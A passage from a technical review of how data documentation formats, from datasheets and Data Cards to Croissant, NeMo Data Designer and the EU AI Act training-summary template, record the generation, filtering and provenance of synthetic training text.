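Later versions do mention generated text. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021), in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, define synthetic text as text produced by an algorithm instead of a person. For datasets consisting entirely of such text, they ask for demographic information, where available, about the speakers in the generator's training data. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, repeat this rule almost word for word in Version 3 of the format. They add a similar rule for software that labels data, which would cover a model judge.

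The rule makes some sense, because a model trained mostly on American writing will tend to write American English. But hardly anyone could supply these figures for a model trained on trillions of words from the web. Two generators trained on the same web pages would also get the same entry, even if one had a system prompt that made it favor cats. And the rule covers only entirely synthetic datasets, so it doesn't apply to a corpus that is half generated text and half web pages.

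If a developer fills in the demographic fields with the details of invented personas, the fields will mislead readers. The company could report the ages, genders and first languages of its teachers, since its prompts specify them. A reader would then think that the corpus shows how a 58-year-old teacher in Lagos writes, when it shows how one model imitates such a person. The suggested entry for the number of language users is also ambiguous, since it could be one for the generator, several thousand for the personas, or many millions for the people who wrote the training data. Under the guides, writers should distinguish facts that people reported about themselves from estimates. A persona's age is neither, so an accurate label would be "assigned in the prompt".

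Other parts of a data statement work better than their datasheet equivalents. For preprocessing, Bender and colleagues recommend an ordered list of steps, with the details of each filter and the version of each tool. This suits rewritten web text well, because the web pages are the source dataset and the generator is a tool that changed them, so its version belongs in the list. When text is written from scratch, the generator has no earlier text to change and does not count as a preprocessing tool. Bender and colleagues also mention API reliability as a possible problem of "capture quality", so a developer whose host cut off long responses could report it there.

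The treatment of source datasets is a weak point. If someone builds dataset B from A, and C from B, the data statement for C should refer only to B. This avoids repetition, but if a model generated A, a user of C has to follow two links to find out how. Bender and colleagues expect links to break and want each statement to work reasonably well alone, but that helps only if its writer knows which details matter.

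### A tick-box for synthetic text

The template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has two tick-boxes for generated data. "Synthetically generated data" is in the list of what the data is about, beside natural phenomena and places, and "Artificially Generated" is among the collection methods, beside crowdsourcing and web scraping. An honestly completed data card will therefore disclose that the text is synthetic, whereas an honestly completed datasheet might not.

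After ticking the box, the developer sees the same fields as for any other collection method. These include the source, the platform, the dates and how often the data changes, but not the prompt. The generator could go under "Platform", though so could the name of the company that hosts it.

The template has detailed fields for a model's name, size, number of layers and latency (how quickly it responds), but they only cover models evaluated on the dataset. A finished card could therefore give the number of layers in a model tested on the corpus and omit the name of the model that generated the corpus.

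"Sampling Methods" can be misread in a similar way. Its options include cluster, stratified and haphazard sampling, which are ways of choosing items from a population. The datasheet also has a question about sampling strategy, with "deterministic" as one possible answer. A developer who always took the generator's most likely token might give that answer to describe how the text was generated, although Gebru and colleagues meant how items were chosen from a larger set.

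The template in *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021) does not fully document generated text, although the project's code page describes it as designed to "comprehensively document any possible dataset". Google Research now calls the playbook a historical example that may not reflect current approaches, so these gaps do not show how Google documents its data today.

The data card guide for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text, tells writers to state whether people or machines produced the source text, and to describe "the people or systems who originally created the data". This would at least make writers think about what generated the text, though they might still consider "a large language model" a sufficient answer.

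### The formats compared

The table shows whether each of the three formats covers the facts that a generation record needs. "Open" means that a question covers the subject but can be answered vaguely.

| Fact | Datasheet | Data statement | Data card |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model wrote the text | Open | Open | Yes, tick-boxes |
| Generator and exact version | No | Only as a tool, for rewritten text | No; "Platform" is nearest |
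| System prompt and template | No | No | No |
| Seed data | Open | Yes, as source datasets | Yes, as sources |
| Order of steps | Open | Yes, for preprocessing | Open |
| Temperature, top-p and other sampling settings | No | No | No |
| Filter rules | Open | Yes | Yes, as exclusion criteria |
| Filter error rates | No | No; quality scores are nearest | No; validation results are nearest |
| Share of candidates rejected | No | No | No; "Sampling rate" is nearest |
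| Whether the developer kept rejected text | Yes, as raw data | Yes, as raw data | No |
| Overlap between generator and judge | No | No | No |
| Size of the finished corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models trained on it, and how | Open | No | Open |

The data card comes closest to recording a filter's performance. Besides validation results, it has a field for "golden questions", which are items with known answers that a team uses to check its annotators. A developer could run a model judge on these and report how many it got wrong. But the field is only for a summary, and it gives a developer who has never measured a judge's error rates no reason to start.

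The established formats omit the overlap between generator and judge because they were designed with human annotators in mind. Bender and colleagues suggest that dataset creators hire annotators whose backgrounds closely match those of the speakers, because such annotators will understand the language better. A developer who applied this advice to models would choose a judge from the generator's own family, which may have learned the same false facts and pass the documents that contain them.

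### Samples and procedures

These gaps have a common cause. The formats treat a dataset as a sample of something that already exists in the world. Their questions therefore concern the population, how the creators chose from it, and whether the choice was representative. A generated corpus is the output of a procedure:

corpus = F(G(w, p, d, s, r))

G is generation, w the generator's weights, p the prompts, d the seed data, s the sampling settings, r the random draws and F the filter. A pipeline with several drafting and rewriting steps repeats this pattern. The established formats include direct questions about only d and parts of F.

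The sampling questions can apply to a synthetic corpus if the population is everything the generator might write. This is mathematically correct, since the weights, prompts and settings give every possible text a probability. But the weights, prompts and settings are also the only exact description of that population, so answering the questions would require a generation record.

Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, makes a broader version of the argument. Ordinary data serves as evidence because people can trace it back to what it describes. Synthetic data imitates observations without describing anything, and developers judge it by how it affects a model's performance. For example, if a vision model fails to recognise people in hats, they can paint hats onto the training images and see whether the model improves. Offenhuber adds in a footnote that such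 data still points to the model that generated it. This point matters most for documentation because it means that synthetic data has an origin to record.

The argument goes too far when applied to text. A generated explanation of photosynthesis makes claims about plants that a biologist can check. The documents in the example are faulty because they contain invented facts. Documentation therefore needs both a record of the procedure and questions about content, and the datasheet's question about errors is still useful.

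A generated corpus should be easier to document than a collection of human writing in one respect. Nobody can recover the age of every person who posted on a forum, but the prompts and settings already exist as files on the developer's computers, and software could copy them into the record. Gebru and colleagues want to make creators reflect, which is a good reason to have a person explain why the team chose a generator, but copying settings such as the temperature by hand only adds a chance of error.

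### Is free text enough?

One can reasonably argue for leaving the formats as they are. Gebru and colleagues say their questions are not complete, and they expect creators to change them. Each part of a datasheet ends with "Any other comments?", a data statement has an "Other" section, and data cards provide space for additional notes throughout. A careful developer could paste the entire prompt into any of these. New questions also take time to answer, and people may abandon a form they find too long.

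The main problem is that cards are hard to compare. One corpus's card might mention a temperature of 0.7 in a paragraph about methods, while another's doesn't mention temperature at all. The second developer may have used the provider's default, not known the value, regarded it as secret or forgotten to include it. Participants in the research by Pushkarna and colleagues wanted to know whether missing information was proprietary or unknown. The researchers also aimed to let readers compare any two cards, which optional comments cannot ensure.

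Checking is also easier with separate fields. Software can confirm that a temperature field contains a number or that a checksum matches a file, but it cannot easily detect that a paragraph lacks a sentence. Pushkarna and colleagues also found that producers deleted blocks of the template that seemed irrelevant and reworded questions to suit their data. When a deleted question later proved relevant, nobody could recover it from the copied card. Since teams drop questions that the template includes, they probably won't add missing ones themselves.

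Fields do not guarantee answers, however. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of model cards, which are similar documents for models. Fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the sections on limitations or environmental impact. The case for separate fields is therefore modest. If a field marked "temperature" is empty, readers can see that the information is missing and ask for it.

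Free text remains the best place for reasons. The three levels of question in data cards would allow for both facts and reasons. A telescope question could be whether a model wrote any of the text, and periscope questions could cover the model's version, prompts and settings. A microscope question could be why the team chose that model and what they tried first.

### How people extend a format

Appel proposes adding four security questions to existing sections of the datasheet. They cover whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely (motivation), defences against attacks (preprocessing), known attacks (uses) and security updates (maintenance). Gebru and colleagues also spread their legal and ethical questions across sections. A datasheet for a synthetic corpus could likewise cover the generator and prompts under collection, and error rates under preprocessing.

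New datasheet questions need careful wording, because a yes-or-no question can be answered without any detail. A plain yes would answer one of Appel's questions, "Were mitigations against adversarial attacks conducted?" Gebru and colleagues usually follow such a question with a request for a description. Without that request, "Did a model write this text?" would be no more useful than the tick-boxes in a data card.

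Appel acknowledges that the people who fill in the form may not have the information, which could lead to incomplete or false answers. A developer who uses a hosted model, for example, lacks information about its weights. Appel also notes that published details could help attackers and that many teams ignore the existing formats. Appel based the questions on a literature review and did not test them. One suggested test is to require only some of an organisation's staff to answer them, attack the systems that both groups build, and compare the results. The proposal shows that new questions are easy to write, but whether they help will remain unclear until someone runs such a trial.

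Data statements changed more slowly and with more testing. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a three-day online workshop in May 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on statements for 29 datasets. The researchers revised the format, compared it with datasheets to find further gaps, and published Version 2 the following year. Version 2 added a table for converting old statements and seven new sections, including one on preprocessing, where filters should now be recorded. Version 3 added sections on distribution and maintenance, which datasheets already had.

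This process finds the gaps that participants notice in their own data. Their data included tweets, biomedical text and proverbs, and they met two and a half years before ChatGPT was released. A similar workshop today with people who build synthetic corpora would probably produce a section on generators.

Licences also affect who can make such changes. The University of Washington does not allow anyone to share adapted versions of its data statement guides, so an outside group that wanted a section on generators would have to publish it separately. Google's licence for its playbook allows modified versions on the same terms, so anyone could add the missing fields to the data card template.

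## What formats have been built for generated data?

Since 2024, several groups have designed formats for generated data, but not all of them meant the same thing by the term. In statistics and medicine, "synthetic data" usually means an artificial dataset that imitates a particular real one, so that researchers can study patterns in tax or hospital records without seeing the records. The 10 million science explanations don't imitate a particular dataset, so a format designed for imitations only partly fits them.

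### Forms for statistical and medical data

The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024) is a short guide from an archive of social and economic data. The dataset's creator completes five sections in prose. The introduction gives the date of generation, a contact address and a dataset name that includes the word "synthetic". The other sections cover the sources, the purpose and limitations, the methodology, and the file structure.

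Under methodology, the creator gives the name and version of each software tool, describes any changes to standard techniques, and explains how to reproduce the dataset, including where to find the code. A creator who cannot share the code should explain why, which lets readers tell whether it was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

The UK Data Service's wording suits tables of numbers. The service asks for the number of variables and observation units in the original data, for correlations and outliers, and for the prefix "synth_" on variable names. It does not mention prompts, temperature or discarded output, but it does ask for random seeds, which let someone with the same code and source data regenerate a table exactly. A seed is much less useful with a hosted language model, because the provider may have changed the weights, so the reproduction steps matter more. To describe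 those steps fully, the company in the science example would have to publish its prompts, settings and order of work, although none of the questions specifically covers them.

In *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) propose a card for artificial scans, clinical notes and patient records. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and want regulators to be able to use the card when a company submits an AI product for approval. The card centres on seven measures of quality, the "7 Cs".

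| Criterion | What it measures | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the data matches real patient data | Similarity of numerical representations of the two |
| Coverage | How much of the variety in real patients the data captures | Variance |
| Constraint | Whether the data respects known anatomical and clinical limits | Share of items that break a limit |
| Completeness | Whether all the details needed for the task are present | Share of required fields present |
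| Compliance | Whether the data meets privacy rules, laws and file standards | Risk of identifying a patient |
| Comprehension | How easily users can understand the generation process | Rating of the documentation's clarity |
| Consistency | Whether quality holds across patient groups and over time | Variance between groups |

A web page helps developers complete the descriptive parts of the card, and a Python library computes the metrics. In the Zamzmi team's example of why one metric is not enough, a language model summarising a patient's record added a symptom, swollen legs, that the record did not contain. Common metrics count the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, so they can miss a single invented fact. The constraint criterion covers such errors. For the science corpus, the matching figure would be the share of documents that contradict known science, which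 was about 0.23% after filtering. Someone still has to find the errors, but this criterion requires a number, whereas a datasheet's question about errors can be answered with a description.

Congruence applies less well to 10 million science lessons by invented teachers, because there is no real collection they ought to match. The card also includes little about how the data was generated. Its template has an entry for the dataset's "origin and generation method" and another for a description of the pipeline, but one sentence would be enough to complete either, and neither mentions the generator's version, the prompts or rejected output. A developer could report a high score for the clarity of the generation record without including much of that record in the card.

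### Cards that software fills in

Software that generates a corpus can also write part of its documentation. *DataDreamer* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes an open-source Python library that does this. A developer builds a workflow from steps such as loading a dataset, prompting a model or filtering with a judge. When the developer publishes the result, the library traces every step and model used to make it and produces a "synthetic data card".

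For each step, the card can include the date and time, the names of datasets and models with links to their cards, and any known licences and citations. It also lists software versions and a "reproducibility fingerprint". The library can tag the dataset as synthetic and name the source model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. One aim is to keep other developers from unknowingly training on generated text.

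The paper includes a worked example. GPT-4 writes 1,000 abstracts of research papers at a temperature of 1.2 and then summarises each one as a tweet. The resulting card names "gpt-4" for both steps and gives the versions of 22 software packages, but it contains neither the prompts nor the temperature. Those values affect only the fingerprint, which the library computes for each step k:

fingerprintₖ = H(inputs and settings of step k, fingerprints of the steps before it)

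H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing the temperature from 1.2 to 1.1 would change the code, but a reader cannot work out the temperature from it. Two researchers can compare codes to confirm that they set up the same workflow, but if the codes differ, they cannot tell whether the prompt or the temperature changed. Matching codes do not guarantee the same generator, since OpenAI could change the model behind the name "gpt-4". Patel and colleagues record the date partly for this reason.

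The missing details exist outside the card, so a developer who publishes only the dataset and its card doesn't share them. The library saves the output of each step in a folder. Patel and colleagues advise researchers to share their prompts, and they make it easy to share the folder together with the code. With the saved responses, other people can rerun the workflow even after a provider withdraws the model. The folder would also contain the text from before a filtering step, including what the filter rejected.

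Patel and colleagues say their cards do not replace ordinary data cards, which cover matters such as possible biases, and they encourage researchers to add whatever software cannot detect. The library also traces only the steps run within its own workflow. If someone else generated the seed data with different software, the library can link to that dataset's card but cannot reconstruct how the data was generated.

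### Croissant: from paragraphs to links

DataDreamer's cards follow the library's own layout. Croissant is a common format for describing datasets in files that many websites and programs can read. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, maintains it.

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (March 2024) added 20 fields for "responsible AI" (RAI) to the core Croissant format. Nineteen hold free text and one holds dates. The extension's designers compared existing documentation toolkits, including data cards, and added what the core format lacked. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), from universities, NASA and companies including Google and Meta, introduced the extension in a paper.

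None of the 20 is about generated data. The recommended types of data collection include surveys, web scraping and focus groups, but a developer whose model wrote the text would have to choose "Others" or a vague option such as "Software Collection". Google's data card template already had tick-boxes for synthetic data, so the extension omits information that one of its sources included. MLCommons listed traceability among the intended uses but left most of the work on it to later releases.

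The specification's examples show how little a computer can check in free text. One describes DICES, a collection of conversations between people and "a generative AI-chatbot", without naming the chatbot. Another describes ROOTS, a multilingual text corpus that draws heavily on the web. The ROOTS example's entry on biases is copied from the DICES example and discusses safety ratings of conversations, which have nothing to do with ROOTS. A program that only tests whether a field contains text would accept both the DICES description and the copied entry.

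Version 1.1 of the main format handles origins differently. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. PROV-O describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, file or prompt. An activity is a process that uses or creates entities, such as generation or filtering. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity. Standard relations connect them. For example, "wasGeneratedBy" links a file to the activity that created it, and "wasDerivedFrom" links the file to its source.

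Links let software trace a corpus back through several stages. If researchers discovered that a generator passes a hidden preference to models trained on its output, a program could use complete PROV-O records to find every published corpus with that generator in its history, including corpora made by rewriting other corpora. With version 1.0 of the RAI fields, the program would have to search paragraphs in which one developer might write the model's full identifier and another just "an LLM". Version 1.1 has the same problem if developers give one model different labels.

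The links can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one MLCommons example, a column of labels is linked to a software agent called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2". In another, each label is linked to its own human annotator. A developer could link each row to its own prompt in the same way. This would suit the earthquake tweets of Delos Reyes and colleagues, where rejected drafts made every prompt different.

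A Croissant 1.1 file must include facts such as the dataset's name, licence, creator and publication date, but describing the data's origins is optional. MLCommons (2026) reported in February that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata, and the Open Data Institute puts the number on Hugging Face alone at over 800,000. Hosting websites create most of the basic fields automatically, so these figures do not measure how many developers have described where their data came from.

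### An entry for the ten million documents

The company in the science example could describe its corpus in Croissant 1.1 as follows. The model names are invented, and the entry omits routine details such as download addresses.

```json
"distribution": [
  {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "kept-documents.jsonl",
    "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "all-documents.jsonl" },
    "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
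      "@type": "prov:Activity",
      "prov:label": "Filtering by a model judge",
      "prov:used": { "@id": "judge-prompt.txt" },
      "prov:wasAssociatedWith": {
        "@type": "prov:SoftwareAgent",
        "prov:label": "examplemodel-small-2026-01-15"
      },
      "gen:documentsBefore": 10000000,
      "gen:documentsAfter": 8840000
    }
  },
  {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "all-documents.jsonl",
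    "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "science-topics.csv" },
    "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
      "@type": "prov:Activity",
      "prov:label": "Generation through a hosted API",
      "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
      "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-03-20T17:00:00Z",
      "prov:used": [
        { "@id": "system-prompt.txt" },
        { "@id": "prompt-template.txt" }
      ],
      "prov:wasAssociatedWith": {
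        "@type": "prov:SoftwareAgent",
        "prov:label": "examplemodel-large-2026-01-15"
      },
      "gen:temperatureRequested": 0.7,
      "gen:temperatureApplied": "unknown"
    }
  }
]
```

The upper block covers the published corpus. It links the corpus to the file of all 10 million documents and lists the judge that removed 1.16 million of them. The lower block covers that file and lists its generator, prompts, topic list and dates. The blocks include facts missing from the company's datasheet, and the similar names of the judge and the generator suggest that the two are related.

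The prefix "prov" marks terms from PROV-O, and "gen" marks terms that the company would have to define itself, because neither PROV-O nor Croissant has a standard term for temperature or for the number of documents before filtering. This lack of standard terms is the main weakness of Croissant 1.1 as a generation record. If another developer calls the same setting "sampling_temp", a program cannot automatically match the two values for comparison.

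A shared vocabulary would solve the problem, and the licence permits one. Only MLCommons may distribute an altered version of the specification, but anyone may publish additions that link to it. A research group could therefore define terms for sampling settings and filter error rates without waiting for Croissant 1.2. The entry above could also include the error rates if the company measured them. Croissant also has a place for a checksum of each file.

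### The NeurIPS requirement

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, already required Croissant files with datasets submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. In May, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must also include a minimal set of responsible AI (RAI) fields.

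The set has eight fields. Five cover limitations, biases, personal information, uses and social impact. A sixth, "hasSyntheticData", records whether the dataset contains synthetic data, as true or false. The other two use PROV-O terms to record source datasets and the activities that produced the data. For synthetic datasets, NeurIPS tells authors to list the seed data as a source and to document "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used" under activities.

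Because the instruction says "or", an author can follow it by giving only the generator's name or only the prompt. The true-or-false field is also coarse, since it is "true" both for a dataset with one generated row and for one with 10 million.

The online form for these fields, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, has better guidance. It calls the synthetic data field "the entry point, not the end point" and asks authors to name the model and version, the seed data and the prompting strategy. It also asks how they validated the output, how closely the output resembles real data and how well models trained on it perform. But NeurIPS "strongly" encourages authors to document the generation process in detail without requiring it, and a description of the "prompting strategy" may include much less than the prompt itself. Neither the form nor the rules mention temperature, top-p or a count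 of rejected outputs.

NeurIPS may reject a submission that omits the RAI answers, whereas the other formats carry no penalty for omission. Reviewers check that the answers are present, and authors have to write them themselves because the hosting websites fill in only the core fields. The requirement should produce more records of synthetic datasets than a voluntary format would, although a short, vague answer can still pass. It applies only to research datasets at one conference, not to companies that train on private corpora.

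### Keeping the rejected text

NVIDIA has built an open-source tool that preserves much more of the generation process. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which has helped generate about 10 trillion tokens. A developer defines a dataset column by column. In the science example, one column would hold a randomly drawn topic, another a persona, a third the prompt and the generator's reply, and a fourth the judge's score.

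These definitions form a configuration that someone else can read, edit and run. If the developer publishes the dataset on Hugging Face through the tool, the upload includes the configuration as "builder_config.json". Someone writing a card afterwards can forget to include a prompt, but the configuration has to contain it because the tool uses the configuration to generate the text.

Greco and colleagues aim for an "auditable recipe". They do not promise that a second run will produce the same text, because hosted models and outside tools can change. The recipe includes seed identifiers, prompt templates, inference settings (including sampling settings), validation thresholds and the instructions for judges. It gives model versions only "where available", so a hosted generator can still be hard to identify.

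They put unusual weight on discarded text because, in their words, "synthetic data is selected, not merely generated". In one project, the tool generated 300,000 candidate examples of database queries. After checks by software and five model judges, NVIDIA kept 96,500 and rejected about 68%. The tool can save rejected records along with their scores and the checks they failed. Without these records, a reader cannot tell whether the rejected examples were broken queries or good ones that a model judge scored poorly.

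Scores are worth storing along with the text. Suppose the science company's judge had scored each document from 1 to 10, and the company had accepted everything that scored 7 or more. An auditor could use the stored scores to find documents that scored 6, read a sample, and judge whether the threshold was too strict. The company could then try a different threshold without paying to generate anything again. Storage space is a weak reason to delete rejected text, since the 1.16 million rejected science documents, at about 2 kilobytes each, would take up roughly 2.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

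Filtering can also upset the balance of a corpus. Greco and colleagues warn that it may remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases, and they advise developers to examine both accepted and rejected records. For example, suppose 5% of candidates are about quantum physics. If the judge rejects half of those and a tenth of everything else, the topic's share falls to about 2.8%:

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.028

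The configuration would show the planned share of 5%. Only the rejected records would show why the topic became rarer.

The tool also removes a row if a request to a model fails permanently, regardless of the row's quality. Long or difficult documents may fail more often, for example when a host cuts off long responses, so a generation record should count these losses separately from rejections.

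The tool has two gaps. Greco and colleagues say an upload contains the dataset, reshaped versions of it and the configuration, but they do not mention the rejected records, so a developer may keep those for internal use without publishing them. The tool also does not measure how often a judge is wrong. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset inherits the weaknesses of its checks, and they recommend human review to calibrate judges when the stakes are high. They also advise using a judge separate from the generator where possible, to reduce "shared blind spots". The configuration names both models, so a reader can see whether the developer followed that advice.

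### An audit of synthetic speech

Few people have tested whether a working pipeline's records are complete enough to trace its output. Chang and Zhu (2026), who both work for Blossom AI, did this for synthetic speech in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*. They audited a private pipeline that produces Japanese recordings about the handover of care. People wrote 32 scenarios, which models turned into notes and checklists of facts, and then into text in spoken-style Japanese. Code and another model ran checks along the way. Speech software then read the text aloud in several voices.

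Chang and Zhu want records to connect an original source to a generated item, then to a fixed list of training data, a training run and finally a model's behaviour. They call the necessary set of facts a "minimal contract", and it includes:

- hashes of the content and of each item
- the seed data and how the developer selected it
- versions of the generator, prompt, temperature setting, code and speech software
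- each item's status before and after filtering
- the fixed list of training data that contains the item
- the training run and the model outputs under study

The contract also requires a type for each link, such as "generated-from", "selected-into" or "reviewed-as". Chang and Zhu justify this with a thought experiment in which two different sources produce identical recordings, and someone later labels one of them with the wrong source. Without typed links, the two records look the same, so no later analysis can identify the true source. Their argument is correct for tracing, but identical files would have identical effects on a model trained on them. Link types matter when someone wants to find the cause of a fault, remove related items or check a licence.

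The five-stage audit covered 113 recordings totalling about 1.55 hours. Chang and Zhu checked identifiers and required fields, and matched each recording with its source, transcript, notes and checklist. They determined what had produced each quality signal and what effect it had. They also tested the training lists for errors and overlaps, and listed generation details and licences.

A simple test for missing fields found only one defect in the records, an empty field in one note. All 113 recordings had unique identifiers and came with a transcript, notes and a checklist. Such a test would miss the more serious problems, which were in the generation details. The pipeline recorded generators under aliases that could point to newer models. Individual clips lacked the versions of the speech software and of the code that produced them, and one prompt that a model used to check the text had no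 version number. Chang and Zhu concluded that nobody could trace the recordings exactly to their origins.

The third stage revealed a less obvious risk, which is that merging different signals can hide which items a model trained on. One signal, from speech recognition software, flagged recordings that might not match their text, and these stayed in the training data. Another marked errors that the team had inserted on purpose, and the team excluded those items. If a developer combined both signals in one column called "quality problem", a reader could not tell the two groups apart. A generation record should therefore state what produced each flag and what the developer did about it.

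The study is small, and its authors examined a pipeline from the inside. The recordings are private, and other researchers can use the materials provided to check the totals but not to repeat the audit. Still, the results are more informative than an untested template because they show which details a team interested in provenance had failed to save. Chang and Zhu also caution that a full chain of records from source to behaviour would identify only possible causes, and that researchers would still need experiments to show that a particular item changed the model.

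### The fields compared

In the table below, "required" means the format calls for the fact or the software records it automatically. "Optional" means the format has a place for the fact, but a finished entry can omit it. "Absent" means a developer could add the fact only in general free text or a custom field. The speech contract comes closest to a full generation record, and the NeMo configuration is the most complete of the records that software produces. None of the seven formats requires a filter's error rates.

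| Fact | UK standard | Medical card | DataDreamer card | Croissant 1.1 | NeurIPS fields | NeMo configuration | Speech contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the data is synthetic | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Generator's name | Required, as software | Optional | Required | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |
| Generator's exact version | Required, as software | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
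| Prompts | Absent | Absent | Absent; affect the fingerprint | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |
| Seed or source data | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Steps in the process | Required | Required | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Sampling settings | Random seeds only | Absent | Absent; affect the fingerprint | Absent | Absent | Optional | Temperature only |
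| Filter rules | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Optional |
| Filter error rates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rejected output | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional, as a source file | Absent | Optional | Required, as filter status |
| Training runs that used the data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |

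## What do developers disclose about generated training data?

Developers who release a synthetic corpus tend to explain how they made it. Companies that keep their training data private disclose much less, although the EU has required them to publish a summary since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. The companies follow the wording of each law closely, so what readers learn about generated text depends largely on what the law requires.

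### Published corpora and private ones

Dataset documentation was uneven well before any law required it. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) looked at 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face and analysed 7,433 dataset cards. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

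The table compares three published corpora with the generated data used to train two commercial models. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies wrote these summaries to comply with EU law.

| Generated data | Generator | Seed data | Amount |
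|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters | Web pages from FineWeb | 486 billion tokens |
| Portuguese corpus of Corrêa and colleagues | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | 15 datasets, including Wikipedia | About 9.3 billion tokens |
| SYNTH | Two small models, fine-tuned on a larger model's examples | Include 130 documents, some about the model itself | Almost 80 billion tokens |
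| Data for GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data for Gemini 3 Pro | "Gemini 3 family" and possibly unnamed models | Not stated | Not stated |

Niklaus and colleagues also published their prompt templates, and Corrêa and colleagues described their filters. Neither commercial summary quotes a prompt or describes a filter specific to generated text. Open accounts also leave out some details, such as the share of generated text for the largest Trinity model.

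Before the companies wrote EU summaries, readers had to rely on the cards released with each model. The think tank Open Future examined several of these cards, and its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the training data entries for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released after the EU duty began, as "very brief" and much like those for earlier models. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites a broader survey with a similar result. In December 2025, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked training data composition among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

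### What the EU template asks

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in and the reasoning behind it.

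The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights, support data protection, show how diverse a model's data is, assist researchers, and make markets more competitive. Model safety is not a separate aim, although the Commission hopes researchers will be able to assess harms associated with the data. The form therefore concentrates on whose work a provider used. For example, providers must list the most relevant internet domains they scraped, which for a large company means the top 10% by amount of content.

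Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that a provider created, or had someone create, to train a model directly on another model's output. The Commission's examples include distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and the use of AI feedback to align a model. The form asks the provider four things:

- whether it created such data
- whether the data is text, images, video or audio
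- which general-purpose models on the market generated it, with links to their own summaries if available
- what other models generated it, including the provider's unreleased ones

For the last of these, the provider must describe the generator's training data in general terms, if it knows what that data was and if copyright holders or others need the information to exercise their rights. The Commission also wants to prevent circumvention. Without this rule, a company could train a private model on pirated books, have it write new text, and list only the new text.

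The company with 10 million science explanations could complete section 2.5 with just three answers: "yes", "text" and "examplemodel-large". As the table shows, these cover little of a generation record.

| Fact | What section 2.5 asks |
|---|---|
| Generator | Name if it is on the market, otherwise "information about" it |
| Generator's exact version | Nothing separate |
| System prompt and template | Nothing |
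| Seed data | Nothing |
| Order of drafting and rewriting steps | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | Nothing |
| Filters and their error rates | Nothing |
| Amount of generated text | Nothing |

On the form, providers must give a "unique identifier" for the model that the summary covers (the Commission's example is "Llama 3.1-405B"), but they only have to give a name for a model that generated training data.

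Section 2.5 excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. The science company used a model judge to remove 1.16 million documents but not to write any, so it would not have to mention the judge in that section. A later section of the form covers filters against illegal content but excludes data selection for other purposes, such as improving a model's abilities. A judge that checks for invented facts could therefore be missing from the summary entirely.

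Rewritten text is harder to classify. The Commission's examples of enrichment are depth maps and text descriptions of images, which add information to an existing item. FinePhrase replaces each web page with a new document, so a model trained on these documents learns directly from the generator's output. Such a corpus probably belongs in section 2.5, but that section has no example of rewritten text, and a provider could argue that it had only enriched its web pages.

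The form also does not show how much of the training text is generated. Providers tick one of three boxes for the total size of their text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A provider that trained a model on 17 trillion tokens would tick the same box whether 1% or half of the text was generated. This omission is serious because Kang and colleagues found that the share of generated text could determine whether it helped or harmed a model.

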